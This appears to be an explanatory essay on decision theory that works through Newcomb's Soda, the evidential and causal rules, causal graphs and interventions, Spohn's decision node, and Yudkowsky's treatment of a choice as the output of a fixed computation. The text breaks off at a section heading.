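# Treating a decision as the output of an algorithm: upstream causes, the soda problem and correlated choices

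## The soda problem and two standard ways to compare choices

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when the outcomes of the available acts are uncertain. Most of it recommends the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility (a number for how much the chooser values it) multiplied by a probability. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement makes no difference to ordinary choices, but it matters when an upstream cause, such as a gene or a drug taken an hour earlier, influences both the choice and how well the chooser will do, and the choice has no effect on that cause. The choice is then evidence about the upstream cause, and philosophers have argued for more than half a century over whether a chooser should act on that evidence.

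One answer treats the decision as the output of a fixed computation, a calculation with a single definite result, like the product of two given numbers. The chooser asks which output would be best. Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky and Soares reworked it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Both works compare the proposal with two older rules, evidential and causal decision theory. An invented drinks trial shows how the older rules can lead to different choices.

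### Newcomb's Soda

In a double-blind trial, a pseudo-random algorithm assigns Chocolate Soda to half of the participants and Vanilla Soda to the other half. After drinking the soda, each participant enters a room with a chocolate ice cream and a vanilla ice cream and eats exactly one of them. Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda produces a strong desire for vanilla. Participants cannot detect either desire by introspection, just as they cannot detect single neurons firing. They can only infer the change in their taste from the ice cream they pick.

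After the study, everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives a million dollars, whatever they ate. Everyone who ate vanilla receives a thousand dollars, whatever they drank.

| | Drank the Chocolate Soda | Drank the Vanilla Soda |
|---|---|---|
| Eats chocolate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Eats vanilla | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The drinker also knows the results for earlier subjects. Of those who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and of those who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk the Vanilla Soda. Half of the subjects drank the Chocolate Soda. They made up 90% of the chocolate eaters and 10% of the vanilla eaters, and these add up to half of all subjects only if half ate chocolate. So 90% of the people who drank each soda went on to eat the matching flavour.

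Which ice cream should the drinker eat? Vanilla pays a thousand dollars more in each column of the table. But most chocolate eaters leave the study with a million dollars, while most vanilla eaters leave with a thousand.

### Two ways to weight the outcomes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on the news that the act is done. Yudkowsky puts the rule into plain English as taking the action that one would be glad to hear one had taken. As a formula:

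EU(a) = Σ u(x) × p(x | a)

Here *a* is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *x*, u(x) is the utility of an outcome, and p(x | a) is the probability of that outcome given that the chooser does *a*. If utility is simply dollars, the soda problem works out like this:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an evidential chooser eats chocolate, which has the higher expected payoff by $799,000. Chocolate would still come out ahead if the soda's effect were much weaker, as long as the share in both statistics, here 90%, were above 50.05%.

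EDT's verdict depends on when the person decides. Suppose participants could commit to a flavour before anyone hands out the sodas. Their commitment would be no evidence about which soda the algorithm will pick, so the chance of the Chocolate Soda would be 50% for either flavour, and vanilla would be worth a thousand dollars more. The same evidential chooser would therefore commit to vanilla in advance but, without the commitment, eat chocolate in the room. Yudkowsky counts this as inconsistent, because a given soda and flavour pay the same amount whenever the person decides. A defender of EDT can answer that the verdict should be expected to change because the two decisions provide different evidence. That answer is coherent, but it makes the advice depend on timing, which has no effect on anyone's payment.

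Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected utility of what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever they cannot affect. Its formula has the same shape with a different probability in it:

EU(a) = Σ u(x) × p(x | do(a))

The expression do(a) stands for making the act happen, as opposed to learning that it has happened, and the graph below gives it an exact meaning. For the moment it is enough that eating an ice cream cannot change which soda the person drank earlier. The chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda stays at 50% for both flavours:

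- Chocolate: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Vanilla: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

A causal chooser eats vanilla. This conclusion doesn't depend on the 50% figure, because vanilla comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever the probability of the Chocolate Soda, as long as that probability is the same for both flavours. This is an instance of the dominance principle, under which a chooser should take the better of two acts if it is better in every possible state of the world and the choice between them cannot affect which state is actual.

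A causal decision theorist can admit that most people who choose vanilla ice cream go home with only a thousand dollars, because they drank the wrong soda. Choosing chocolate ice cream would not have changed which soda they drank, and they would have lost the thousand dollars too.

### The same problem as a causal graph

The difference between p(x | a) and p(x | do(a)) is easiest to see in a causal graph, a diagram with one variable for each relevant fact and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Yudkowsky takes the method from *Causality* (2000), a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The soda problem needs four variables and three arrows:

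million ← soda → choice → thousand

The soda influences the choice of ice cream and determines whether the drinker gets the million. The choice determines whether the drinker gets the thousand. No arrow runs from the choice to the soda or to the million, and these absences are as much a part of the model as the arrows are. Write *s*, *c*, *m* and *t* for values of the soda, the choice, the million and the thousand. The graph then amounts to the claim that their joint probability splits into one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's direct causes:

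p(s, c, m, t) = p(s) × p(c | s) × p(m | s) × p(t | c)

The first factor is the pseudo-random assignment, the second is the soda's effect on appetite, and the last two are the rules for payment.

Suppose that somebody, whether an observer or the drinker, learns that the drinker has chosen chocolate. The causal arrow runs from soda to choice, but the choice is still evidence about the soda, just as a wet pavement is evidence of rain without causing it. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the drinker had Chocolate Soda is now the chance that a Chocolate Soda drinker picks chocolate (0.9), times the prior chance of that soda (0.5), divided by the overall chance of picking chocolate (0.5), which gives 0.9. Because the soda also determines whether the drinker gets the million, the probability of the million rises from 50% to 90% as well. The $900,000 in the evidential calculation comes entirely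 from this 90% chance.

The route from choice to million runs through the soda alone, so knowledge of the soda closes it. A known fact screens off A from B when, given that fact, learning A tells nothing more about B. In the graph the soda screens off the choice from the million. Somebody who has read the label on the bottle already knows whether the drinker will get the million, and learns nothing further about it from the ice cream:

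p(m | s, c) = p(m | s)

Yudkowsky gives another example, in which a gene makes people like grapes and also makes them spontaneously combust. Seeing a stranger eat grapes is an alarming sign, but someone who already knows they carry the gene has no further cause for alarm if they eat more grapes.

Screening off also explains why the drinker must not notice the soda's effect. If they could feel the craving and recognise it, they would already know which soda they had drunk when they chose an ice cream. The choice would then give no further evidence about the million, and even an evidential chooser would eat vanilla for the extra thousand. The philosopher Ellery Eells based a defence of EDT on this idea in 1984. It is known as the tickle defence, after the felt urge (the "tickle") that reveals the upstream cause. The soda problem blocks the simple version by stipulating that the drinker cannot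 detect the desire through introspection. Eells had a longer version for people who cannot observe their own motives, in which the chooser treats a tentative decision as evidence, reconsiders in light of it, and repeats this until the decision settles. Yudkowsky points out that nothing guarantees it will settle.

Intervention is the other operation on the graph. To intervene on a variable is to set it to a value after deleting the arrows into it. For do(choice = chocolate), one deletes the arrow from soda to choice, drops the factor p(c | s), and puts chocolate in as a given:

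p(s, m, t | do(c)) = p(s) × p(m | s) × p(t | c)

With the arrow into the choice gone, choosing a flavour no longer changes the probability of each soda, which stays at the 50% set by the assignment. The arrow out of the choice remains, so the thousand dollars still depends on the ice cream flavour. Similarly, pouring water on the pavement makes it slippery but doesn't make rain more likely. If an experimenter ignored the participants' wishes and assigned their ice cream flavours by coin toss, the flavour a participant ate would give no information about which soda they had drunk.

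In the soda problem, EDT and CDT use the same utilities, payment rules and statistics. They differ only in whether they keep the factor p(c | s). CDT removes it by treating the chooser's act as though it had no causes, a description that Yudkowsky and others reject.

### A predictor, a gene and a lesion

The soda takes its name from an older puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser may take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The contents can no longer change. Yudkowsky and Soares set her accuracy at 99%, so EDT values taking only box B at $990,000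 and taking both at $11,000. An evidential chooser therefore takes only box B ("one-boxes"). A causal chooser treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes ("two-boxes"), because both together are worth $1,000 more than box B alone whether or not the million is there. Evidential choosers will usually get $1,000,000 and causal choosers $1,000. Many causal decision theorists accept this and reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality.

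The second family of cases goes by the name of Solomon's problem, after a version about King Solomon that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. Yudkowsky tells it with chewing gum. A first study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. A second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks the deaths down accordingly:

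| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has CGTA | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks CGTA | 8% die | 11% die |

Within each row gum lowers the risk, and a test-tube experiment shows that saliva from chewing gum can kill the bacteria responsible. Chewers die more often because the gene makes people susceptible to abscesses and also gives them a tendency to chew, which the researchers in the story put down to natural selection favouring a protective habit in carriers. (The two studies do not quite fit together. No mixture of 89% and 8% averages 90%, and none of 99% and 11% gets down to 10%. The argument needs only a large gap between chewers and abstainers, which the table does allow.)

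The two rules average the two rows differently. An evidential chooser weights them by the chance of having the gene given the decision, and a causal chooser by the chance of having it in the whole population. Suppose that half the population has CGTA, and that the gene is present in 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers. The evidential average gives a chewer an 81% chance of dying and an abstainer a 20% chance, so the evidential chooser abstains. The causal average gives 48.5% with gum and 55% without it, so the causal chooser chews. Most people side with the causal chooser here, since a person who gives up gum keeps the same genes and loses the gum's protection.

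Much of the literature uses cigarettes in place of gum. In the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm in the example. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that smoking is worth $1,000 to the chooser and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. As in the gum problem, an upstream cause leads to both the act and the disaster, and the act brings a small benefit of its own. The causal chooser smokes, while the evidential chooser refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky preferred gum because real cigarettes do cause cancer, and people reasoning about an example tend to fall back on what they know about the world.

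In Newcomb's Soda, as in the gum and lesion problems, the act is a symptom of a cause it cannot affect. That cause is a drink the chooser has just had, rather than a condition of the body. The payoffs are copied from Newcomb's problem. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% accurate, EDT values one box at $900,000 and two boxes at $101,000, the same values it gives chocolate and vanilla in the soda problem. In both problems the causal comparison favours the other option by $1,000. An evidential chooser who one-boxes must therefore also eat chocolate, and a causal chooser who eats vanilla must also two-box.

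Combining the two rules does not treat the two problems differently either. Nozick suggested in 1993 that people weigh evidential and causal expected utility together. Evidential expected utility favors one box and chocolate by $799,000, while causal expected utility favors two boxes and vanilla by $1,000. A weighted mixture therefore recommends one box and chocolate if the evidential side gets more than 1/800 of the weight, and two boxes and vanilla if it gets less.

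Yet people do choose one box with vanilla. Yudkowsky put both problems, with 90% figures throughout, to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and all settled on vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate and then asked to reconsider. Four friends are very little evidence about people in general, and one of the three felt that the two answers were somehow inconsistent, but their choices do show that the combination can appeal to someone with no theory to defend.

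This combination would also earn the most on average. Gibbard and Harper held that a rational chooser could not have it, because Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem share a structure. In both, some background process settles the large prize, and the act affects only the small one. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the structures match, and Nozick had already challenged one-boxers to name the difference. The obvious candidate is that the predictor works by modelling how the chooser decides, and the soda does not. But neither formula takes this into account. Conditioning treats both the soda and the prediction as things the choice is evidence about, and intervention treats both as things the choice cannot affect. Can one model a choice as having causes, ignore the soda when comparing the flavours, and still respond to a predictor who simulates the chooser?

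## What goes wrong when a choice is cut off from its causes

The soda and the predictor pose the same difficulty for a decision rule, and a small change to the expected utility formula makes it exact. Write *a* for an act and *v* for a state of the world that the act cannot affect but that matters to the payoff, such as whether the million is on its way. Then

EU(a) = Σ u(a, v) × q(v; a)

where the sum runs over the possible states, u(a, v) is the utility of doing *a* in state *v*, and q(v; a) is the weight the chooser gives to *v* when considering *a*. Now suppose that an upstream cause of the act also helps to settle *v*. Act and state will be correlated, although neither produces the other. The upstream problem is to say which of these correlations should affect the weights.

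EDT weights each possible upstream cause v by p(v | a), so it counts every correlation between the cause and the act a, while CDT uses p(v) and counts none. Someone who wants to eat vanilla in the soda problem and also take one box in Newcomb's problem needs weights that are the same for both acts when the cause is a soda, but differ when it is a way of thinking that a predictor has examined.

### Modelling one's own choice as uncaused

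CDT keeps its weights constant by deleting the arrows into the act from the graph. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl calls this a "mini-surgery" and prefers it to plain conditioning because conditioning would lead to absurd choices. If they reasoned this way, patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

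A visit to the doctor is evidence of illness because illness leads people to see doctors, but causal surgery leaves the visit with no cause. Yudkowsky objects that nobody treats other people's choices as uncaused when predicting them. A passer-by is more likely to stoop for a $50 bill than for a $1 bill, and we couldn't predict even that if decisions had no causes.

Yudkowsky illustrates the double standard with Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. Whenever a player takes only box B, Bob correctly infers that the million is inside. In his graph of those players, the choice and the prediction have a common cause. But when his own turn comes, he deletes the arrow into his choice and concludes that the contents of the box have no connection with what he does. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

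### What a node without parents means

A causal theorist can answer that the surgery was never meant to make anything uncaused. If somebody hoses down a pavement, its wetness has a cause, namely the person with the hose. Yudkowsky discusses an alternative graph, which Pearl proposed in 1988, that puts this person into the picture. It keeps every arrow into the variable X and gives X one more parent, F, which stands for the decision to manipulate it:

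- If F is idle, X depends on its usual causes with the usual probabilities.
- If F = do(x), X takes the value *x* with certainty, and the usual causes make no difference.

Conditioning on F = do(x) then gives the same probabilities as the surgery, provided that F has no parents in the graph. Ordinary conditioning can therefore replace surgery, but now it is the decision F that seems to lack a cause.

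Yudkowsky warns against reading the graph that way. In a graph of rain, sprinklers and slippery pavements, the season has no parents either, and everyone knows that seasons come from the tilt and orbit of the Earth. To draw a node without parents is only to claim independence: the background factors behind that variable have no connection with the background factors behind the others. This is the Markov condition. If u₁ to uₙ are the unmodelled influences on *n* variables, it requires that

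p(u₁, …, uₙ) = p(u₁) × … × p(uₙ)

The season would fail the test if, say, the Earth's distance from the Sun made pavements slippery by some route other than wetting them.

A coin toss passes this test, which is why medical researchers use one to decide which patients get the drug and which the placebo. The toss has physical causes, and a physicist with good enough software might be able to predict it, but those causes have nothing to do with which patients would have recovered anyway. A doctor's judgement usually fails the test because people adapt their decisions to the information they have. If a doctor gives the new drug to the sickest patients, their poor prospects can make it look less effective than it is. Yudkowsky's example is a researcher who pours water on pavements to see whether this brings rain, but keeps putting off the experiment until the rain stops.

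A pseudo-random program is as good as a coin for assigning patients in a drug trial, unless someone has already run it from the same starting number to assign the same patients in an earlier trial. Even perfectly random tosses would be useless if researchers reused the list this way, because they couldn't separate the second drug's effects from the first's. The trial needs independent assignments, and randomness is a convenient way to get them.

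By this standard, the soda drinker's choice resembles the doctor's judgement, because nine in ten drinkers choose the flavour associated with their soda. A drinker could accurately draw the decision without parents in a causal graph if they tossed a coin for the flavour, but not if they went by appetite. If it is right to ignore the soda when choosing a flavour, the reason can't be that the choice is independent of the soda.

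### A side bet on the prediction

A false assumption of independence can cost money, even by a two-boxer's own standards. Suppose the predictor has never been wrong and has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games. A causal chooser concludes that the box has a 63% chance of being full now. Yudkowsky adds a third button to the usual two. It takes both boxes and stakes $100 on a bet that pays 5-for-1, or $500, if box B is full. The chooser presses one button once and cannot add or cancel the bet later.

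| Button | What the causal chooser expects | What the button brings |
|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $630,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $631,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes and the bet | $631,215 | $900 |

The bet appears to be worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so the chooser presses the third button. But the predictor foresaw the two-boxing and left box B empty, so the chooser loses the $100. A causal theorist cannot blame this loss on a predictor who rewards irrationality, because the chooser could have seen that a person about to take both boxes should not bet that box B is full.

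Causal theorists reply that a chooser should treat the act as free while deliberating, but that nobody has to treat it as free when predicting it. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, traces the strict form of this view through much of decision theory, including Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, a belief that one will do something follows from the intention to do it, so the belief can't help form the intention, and a model of the deliberation should contain no probabilities for the chooser's own acts. Since an arrow into a variable requires conditional probabilities for that variable, the act has no parents in the model, though it may still have causes in the world.

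The strict form doesn't help with the side bet, though, because a chooser who assigns no probability to taking both boxes has no way to get from 63% down to the right figure. It also conflicts with ordinary experience. Spohn points out that people predict their own acts all the time (for example, that they will brush their teeth tonight) and have more data about themselves than about anyone else.

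A milder form lets the chooser treat a leaning as evidence. Let *r* be the chooser's own probability of taking both boxes. With a perfect predictor, the chance that box B is full is then 1 − r. The bet is worth $500 × (1 − r) − $100, which is negative when *r* is above 80%. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one at every value of *r*, so the chooser can only lean further towards both. As *r* approaches 1, the bet looks almost certain to lose, and the chooser presses the second button, expects $1,000 and gets it.

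The same correction works for the soda. Suppose a drinker about to eat vanilla can also bet $100, at 5-for-1, that they drank the Chocolate Soda. If they put the probability at 50%, the bet looks worth $150. But only one vanilla eater in ten drank the Chocolate Soda, and if that statistic applies to this drinker, the bet is worth minus $50. The drinker should refuse it and still eat vanilla. Using 10% for both flavours, vanilla is worth $101,000 and chocolate $100,000. A correlation with an upstream cause can therefore change the value of a bet without affecting the comparison between the flavours.

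So the milder reply rescues the causal chooser from the side bet, but Yudkowsky also objects to how the chooser evaluates the act not performed. The chooser is sure that box B is empty, and so calculates that taking it alone would bring nothing. Yet if the chooser did take it alone, out of curiosity, it would contain a million dollars. The causal theorist has to say that someone about to try this should have held different beliefs beforehand. This is consistent, but it means that the chooser's predictions are reliable only for the act already settled on, when the calculation was meant to compare that act with another.

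### Are acts interventions?

Philosophers who work with causal graphs have argued over whether a decision counts as an intervention. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek proposed that much of the quarrel between EDT and CDT is misplaced. They argued that both sides can use the evidential formula, with the evidential theorist conditioning on the act and the causal theorist conditioning on an intervention that brings the act about. The two sides then disagree about a factual question, which is what causes decisions. Hitchcock extended the proposal to cases with crystal balls and time travellers in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016).

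Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, defines an intervention as an outside cause that sets a variable to a value by means causally independent of the variable's other causes. For the soda drinker, this would have to be an impulse that the soda did not influence. Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, doubts that choosers generally have such a cause available. He describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser's dispositions fully determine the choice, and the predictor occasionally errs only because she cannot see all of them. Nothing can then serve as an intervention, but the chooser still has a decision to make, as does a robot whose program fixes what it will do. In another version, random electrical fluctuations in the chooser's muscles break the link between disposition and act.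 But the chooser does not control these fluctuations, so it would be odd to assess one-boxing by supposing that a twitch caused it.

A third objection, which Schwarz takes from Stern, applies even if the chooser can intervene. Suppose a chooser gives 50% probability to each of two hypotheses about the chances. On the first, a certain intervention and a good outcome each have a 90% chance of happening, and on the second each has a 10% chance. Both hypotheses treat the two events as independent. The probability of the good outcome is initially 50%. Learning that the intervention has occurred raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, and that of the good outcome to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A chooser who conditions on interventions will therefore favour this one because it is evidence for the first hypothesis, which is how the chocolate eater reasons about the soda.

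Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, adapts an older form of CDT, due to David Lewis, to causal models. In Schwarz's rendering, the chooser lists the causal hypotheses K, works out the expected utility of an act under each, and averages the results with present credences:

EU(a) = Σ p(K) × Σ u(o) × p(o | do(a), K)

The outer sum runs over the hypotheses and the inner one over the outcomes *o*. The act cannot shift the weights p(K), so it no longer matters what the act is evidence for. Schwarz went on to argue that the do(a) is then redundant. In the soda problem the two hypotheses are the two sodas. The soda screens off the flavour from the million, so ordinary conditioning under each hypothesis already gives CDT's values for the two flavours. (In a follow-up post, Schwarz, in *IDT again*, reported that Stern had since persuaded him that things were not so easy.)

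This is the best answer to the charge that CDT treats choices as uncaused. If the redundancy argument holds, the chooser can draw every arrow into the act and admit that the act is evidence about the soda, without using that evidence in the weights. But the contents of box B are included in the hypotheses in the same way as the soda, so Bob can correctly describe the causes of his choice and the formula will still have him take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

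Stern's later work further weakens the link between acts and interventions. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) considers people who are unsure whether they are intervening, and concludes that neither EDT nor CDT gives the right verdict in every context. Even a clear intervention may lack the independence a causal theorist wants. In *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern examines choosers who already have evidence about the result of their choice. To adapt the soda problem, suppose a trustworthy source tells the drinker that they will win exactly one of the two prizes. If they eat chocolate, the prize must be the million, and if they eat vanilla, it must be the thousand. The flavour they eat is now conclusive evidence about which soda they drank, even if a coin toss picked the flavour. Stern proposes a new rule for taking such evidence into account.

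The question also arises in applied causal modelling. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask what would justify a careful decision maker in treating actions as interventions. They start with models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, then look for assumptions, mostly about symmetry, that would justify doing so.

### Spohn's decision node

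Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976. The 2012 paper keeps the causal theory and changes the graph. Most authors use a single node for the decision and the act. Spohn separates them: the decision state is the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, and the act is what the person then does. In Newcomb's problem the decision state is a common cause:

prediction ← decision state → act

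Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph in 1982, but with some unknown factor further upstream:

prediction ← unknown factor → decision state → act

In Eells's graph, choosers who know their own decision state learn nothing about the prediction from the act, so they should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the state of having decided on one box leads the predictor to fill box B. One-boxing is then the better decision by ordinary causal reasoning, and no arrow runs backwards in time. If one leaves the decision state out of the graph, an arrow from the act to the earlier prediction replaces it. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", which reflects the omitted common cause.

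Spohn's model case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on drinking. Someone who leaves the decision until noon has no reason to drink, and someone who foresees this can hardly form the intention. But a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth more than avoiding a few hours of sickness. Spohn's chooser therefore decides before midnight to drink the toxin, and drinks it at noon without thinking about it again. Spohn answers the objection that one could always reconsider at noon by arguing that a person who even entertains reconsidering had not really decided.

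Three stories about smoking show how Spohn treats causes of the decision state differently from its effects. If smoking causes cancer, one should not smoke. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, as the lesion does in the smoking lesion problem, one may as well smoke. In the third story, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that does not involve smoking. Spohn holds that a rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. The soda, like the gene, is upstream of the decision state, while the predictor's guess in Newcomb's problem, like the cancer in the third story, is downstream of it. Spohn's graph therefore supports choosing vanilla in the soda problem and one box in Newcomb's problem, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT in its usual form supports.

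The model has two weak points, the first of which Spohn admits. The chooser in Newcomb's problem typically hears about the game after the predictor has moved, so the decision seems to come too late to cause the prediction. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to one box all along and discovers the commitment by deliberating, much as people have always believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. A standing disposition to decide in a certain way could certainly influence a predictor, but calling it a decision already made stretches the word. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph.

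The other weak point is a condition Spohn takes from Eells, that choosers know their own decision state when they decide. In the soda problem, the drinker doesn't know part of that state, because the desire is undetectable. The flavour therefore remains evidence about the soda unless the drinker also cuts the arrow from the soda into the decision state, which repeats the surgery one step further upstream.

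*Decision theory*, a LessWrong post on Pearl's graphs, considers a chooser who cuts its "innards", the physical machinery between its senses and its actions, off from their causes. This chooser takes one box when a predictor has scanned that machinery. The discussion below the post explains that wherever the chooser makes the cut, it must treat that node as uncorrelated with everything except the node's effects. A chooser who cuts at the act therefore ignores the predictor. Cutting at the innards lets the chooser respond to the predictor's scan, but it still ignores a distant person who has never examined the chooser and reaches the same answer by the same reasoning.

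## The choice as the output of a fixed computation

Two strangers who multiply the same numbers get the same product, even if they never communicate. For the same reason, they will agree on a choice if they reason about it in the same way. A graph made up only of physical events doesn't represent this agreement well, and moving the cut from one physical event to another doesn't fix that. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result of the reasoning.

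### Algorithms and computations

An algorithm is a procedure whose output can vary with its inputs. "Multiply" is an algorithm, and so is "multiply by 987", which still needs one more number. A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, such as "multiply 678 by 987", so its output is fixed too. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who confuses the two will run into paradoxes. Two working calculators can show different products if their users entered different numbers, but they must show the same result if both compute 678 × 987.

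The same distinction applies to choices. "Pick the flavour with the highest expected utility" is an algorithm whose inputs are a person's utilities and beliefs. It returns vanilla for some people and chocolate for others. Filling in one drinker's utilities and beliefs turns it into a computation with a definite answer, although the drinker won't know the answer before working it out.

### Two calculators

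Distant events often correlate for ordinary physical reasons. Suppose somebody rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. At each place an assistant rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slips must be at least 4, so the sum on Neptune can't be 4. Without knowing the Mongolian sum, the chance of a 4 on Neptune was one in twelve. A graph that leaves out the envelopes would wrongly treat the sums as independent. Adding a variable for the number on the slips, with an arrow to each sum, corrects this. Once an observer has read that number, the sum on Neptune gives no further information about the sum in Mongolia.

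Yudkowsky then replaces the envelopes with calculators. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune will each multiply 678 by 987 and display the result. No signal could pass between them in time to make a difference. An observer has already inspected both machines transistor by transistor and confirmed that both will do this multiplication. The observer hasn't worked out the answer, but knows from a reliable source that it is either 669186 or 669168, and gives each a probability of 50%.

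There is no unopened envelope this time. The two machines are alike because they came from the same factory, but the observer already knows the complete state of each, and that knowledge screens off the factory and everything else upstream. By the rules for causal graphs, whatever uncertainty remains about the two displays should be independent. That would make all four combinations equally likely:

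| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Probability if independent | Probability the observer should assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 25% | 50% |

Nobody would bet as if the two results were independent. The observer might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, or $1 for one that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669168. But it would be foolish to pay even 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen, although independence would make that ticket worth $25. A $2 ticket that pays $2.10 if either happens guarantees a profit of 10 cents, whereas under independence it would pay out only 75% of the time and be worth less than $1.58.

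So the graph needs an output node, a variable that stands for the unknown result of the computation and has arrows to all its instances:

machine in Mongolia → display in Mongolia ← output of 678 × 987 → display on Neptune ← machine on Neptune

The state of each machine determines which computation it carries out, and the output node supplies the result. Write *k* for the possible values of the output node, and *m* and *n* for the numbers that the two displays show. With the states of both machines known, the graph gives

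p(m, n) = Σ p(k) × p(m | k) × p(n | k)

where the sum runs over the two candidate answers. For 669186 on both displays this comes to 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0, or 50%, as it should.

People can learn the output node's value only from something physical that the node has an arrow to, such as a pocket calculator, a page of long multiplication or a calculation done in the head. An observer who learns the product in any of these ways can predict what both distant displays will show. The only uncertainty left comes from local accidents, such as a stray particle hitting a transistor, which are independent of each other.

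The node also works like a common cause when accidents leave the evidence mixed. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky posted in August 2009, describes three slightly unreliable calculators working out 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. An observer would conclude that the third had probably failed. If 56,088 and 56,086 were the only possible answers, equally likely at first, and each calculator had an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong one, the probability of 56,088 would now be 99%. A doctor would reason the same way about three imperfect tests for one disease.

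### Uncertainty about a fixed number

Probability measures how much an observer knows, so it can apply to a product such as 678 × 987 as well as to a die roll. A statistician may object that the product is not random: it either equals 669186 or it doesn't, so a 50% chance is nonsense. Yudkowsky replies that the same objection would rule out probabilities for a die roll that somebody has already written down and sealed in an envelope, since that number is fixed too.

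In decision theory, there is a more practical reply. Suppose someone who hasn't done the multiplication must accept one of two gambles. In one, they die if the first of the two candidate answers is correct. In the other, they die unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so they have a 94% chance of dying. A sensible person would choose the gamble on the multiplication. Enough choices like this would reveal a degree of belief close to 50%, and calculating expected utility requires such a number, whether or not a statistician would call it a probability.

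This shows that people need probabilities for arithmetic they are unsure about, but these probabilities break a rule of ordinary probability theory, which gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. Yudkowsky appeals to the Dutch book argument, which says that a person whose betting odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But that argument also counts against the observer's 50%. Anyone who has done the multiplication can sell the observer a 50-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the answer is 669168, and the ticket loses in every possible world, because the answer is 669186. A person who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need an output node. Yudkowsky presents these probabilities as a way to cope with lacking that knowledge, and his only suggestion for setting them, for the moment, is to ask a human mathematician.

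For Yudkowsky, the node represents uncertainty about mathematics, which combines with uncertainty about physical facts according to the same rules of dependence and screening off. He rejects a literal reading of the arrows, in which a number causes a screen on Neptune to light up. A graph is a tool for making correct predictions, and it may include things that have no term in fundamental physics, such as computations and calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise take no position on what computations are, and say that they speak of a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition.

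The arrows must run from the output node to the screens, because the arithmetic determines what the screens display. If a vandal paints 669168 on the Mongolian screen, that is no reason to expect the display on Neptune to change, or to doubt the multiplication tables.

Some commenters on *Decision theory*, the LessWrong post on ways to cut a graph, would rather do without the node. One likens "platonic computation" to phlogiston. Another suggests relating the two physical processes directly, just as one can call two plants similar without supposing that both are copies of an ideal plant. This is a reasonable view of what exists, and for two calculators it would give the same predictions as the node. But ten calculators would need 45 pairwise links, all kept consistent with one another, while one output node needs ten arrows. The node also gives the chooser a single place to intervene.

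### The decision becomes an output

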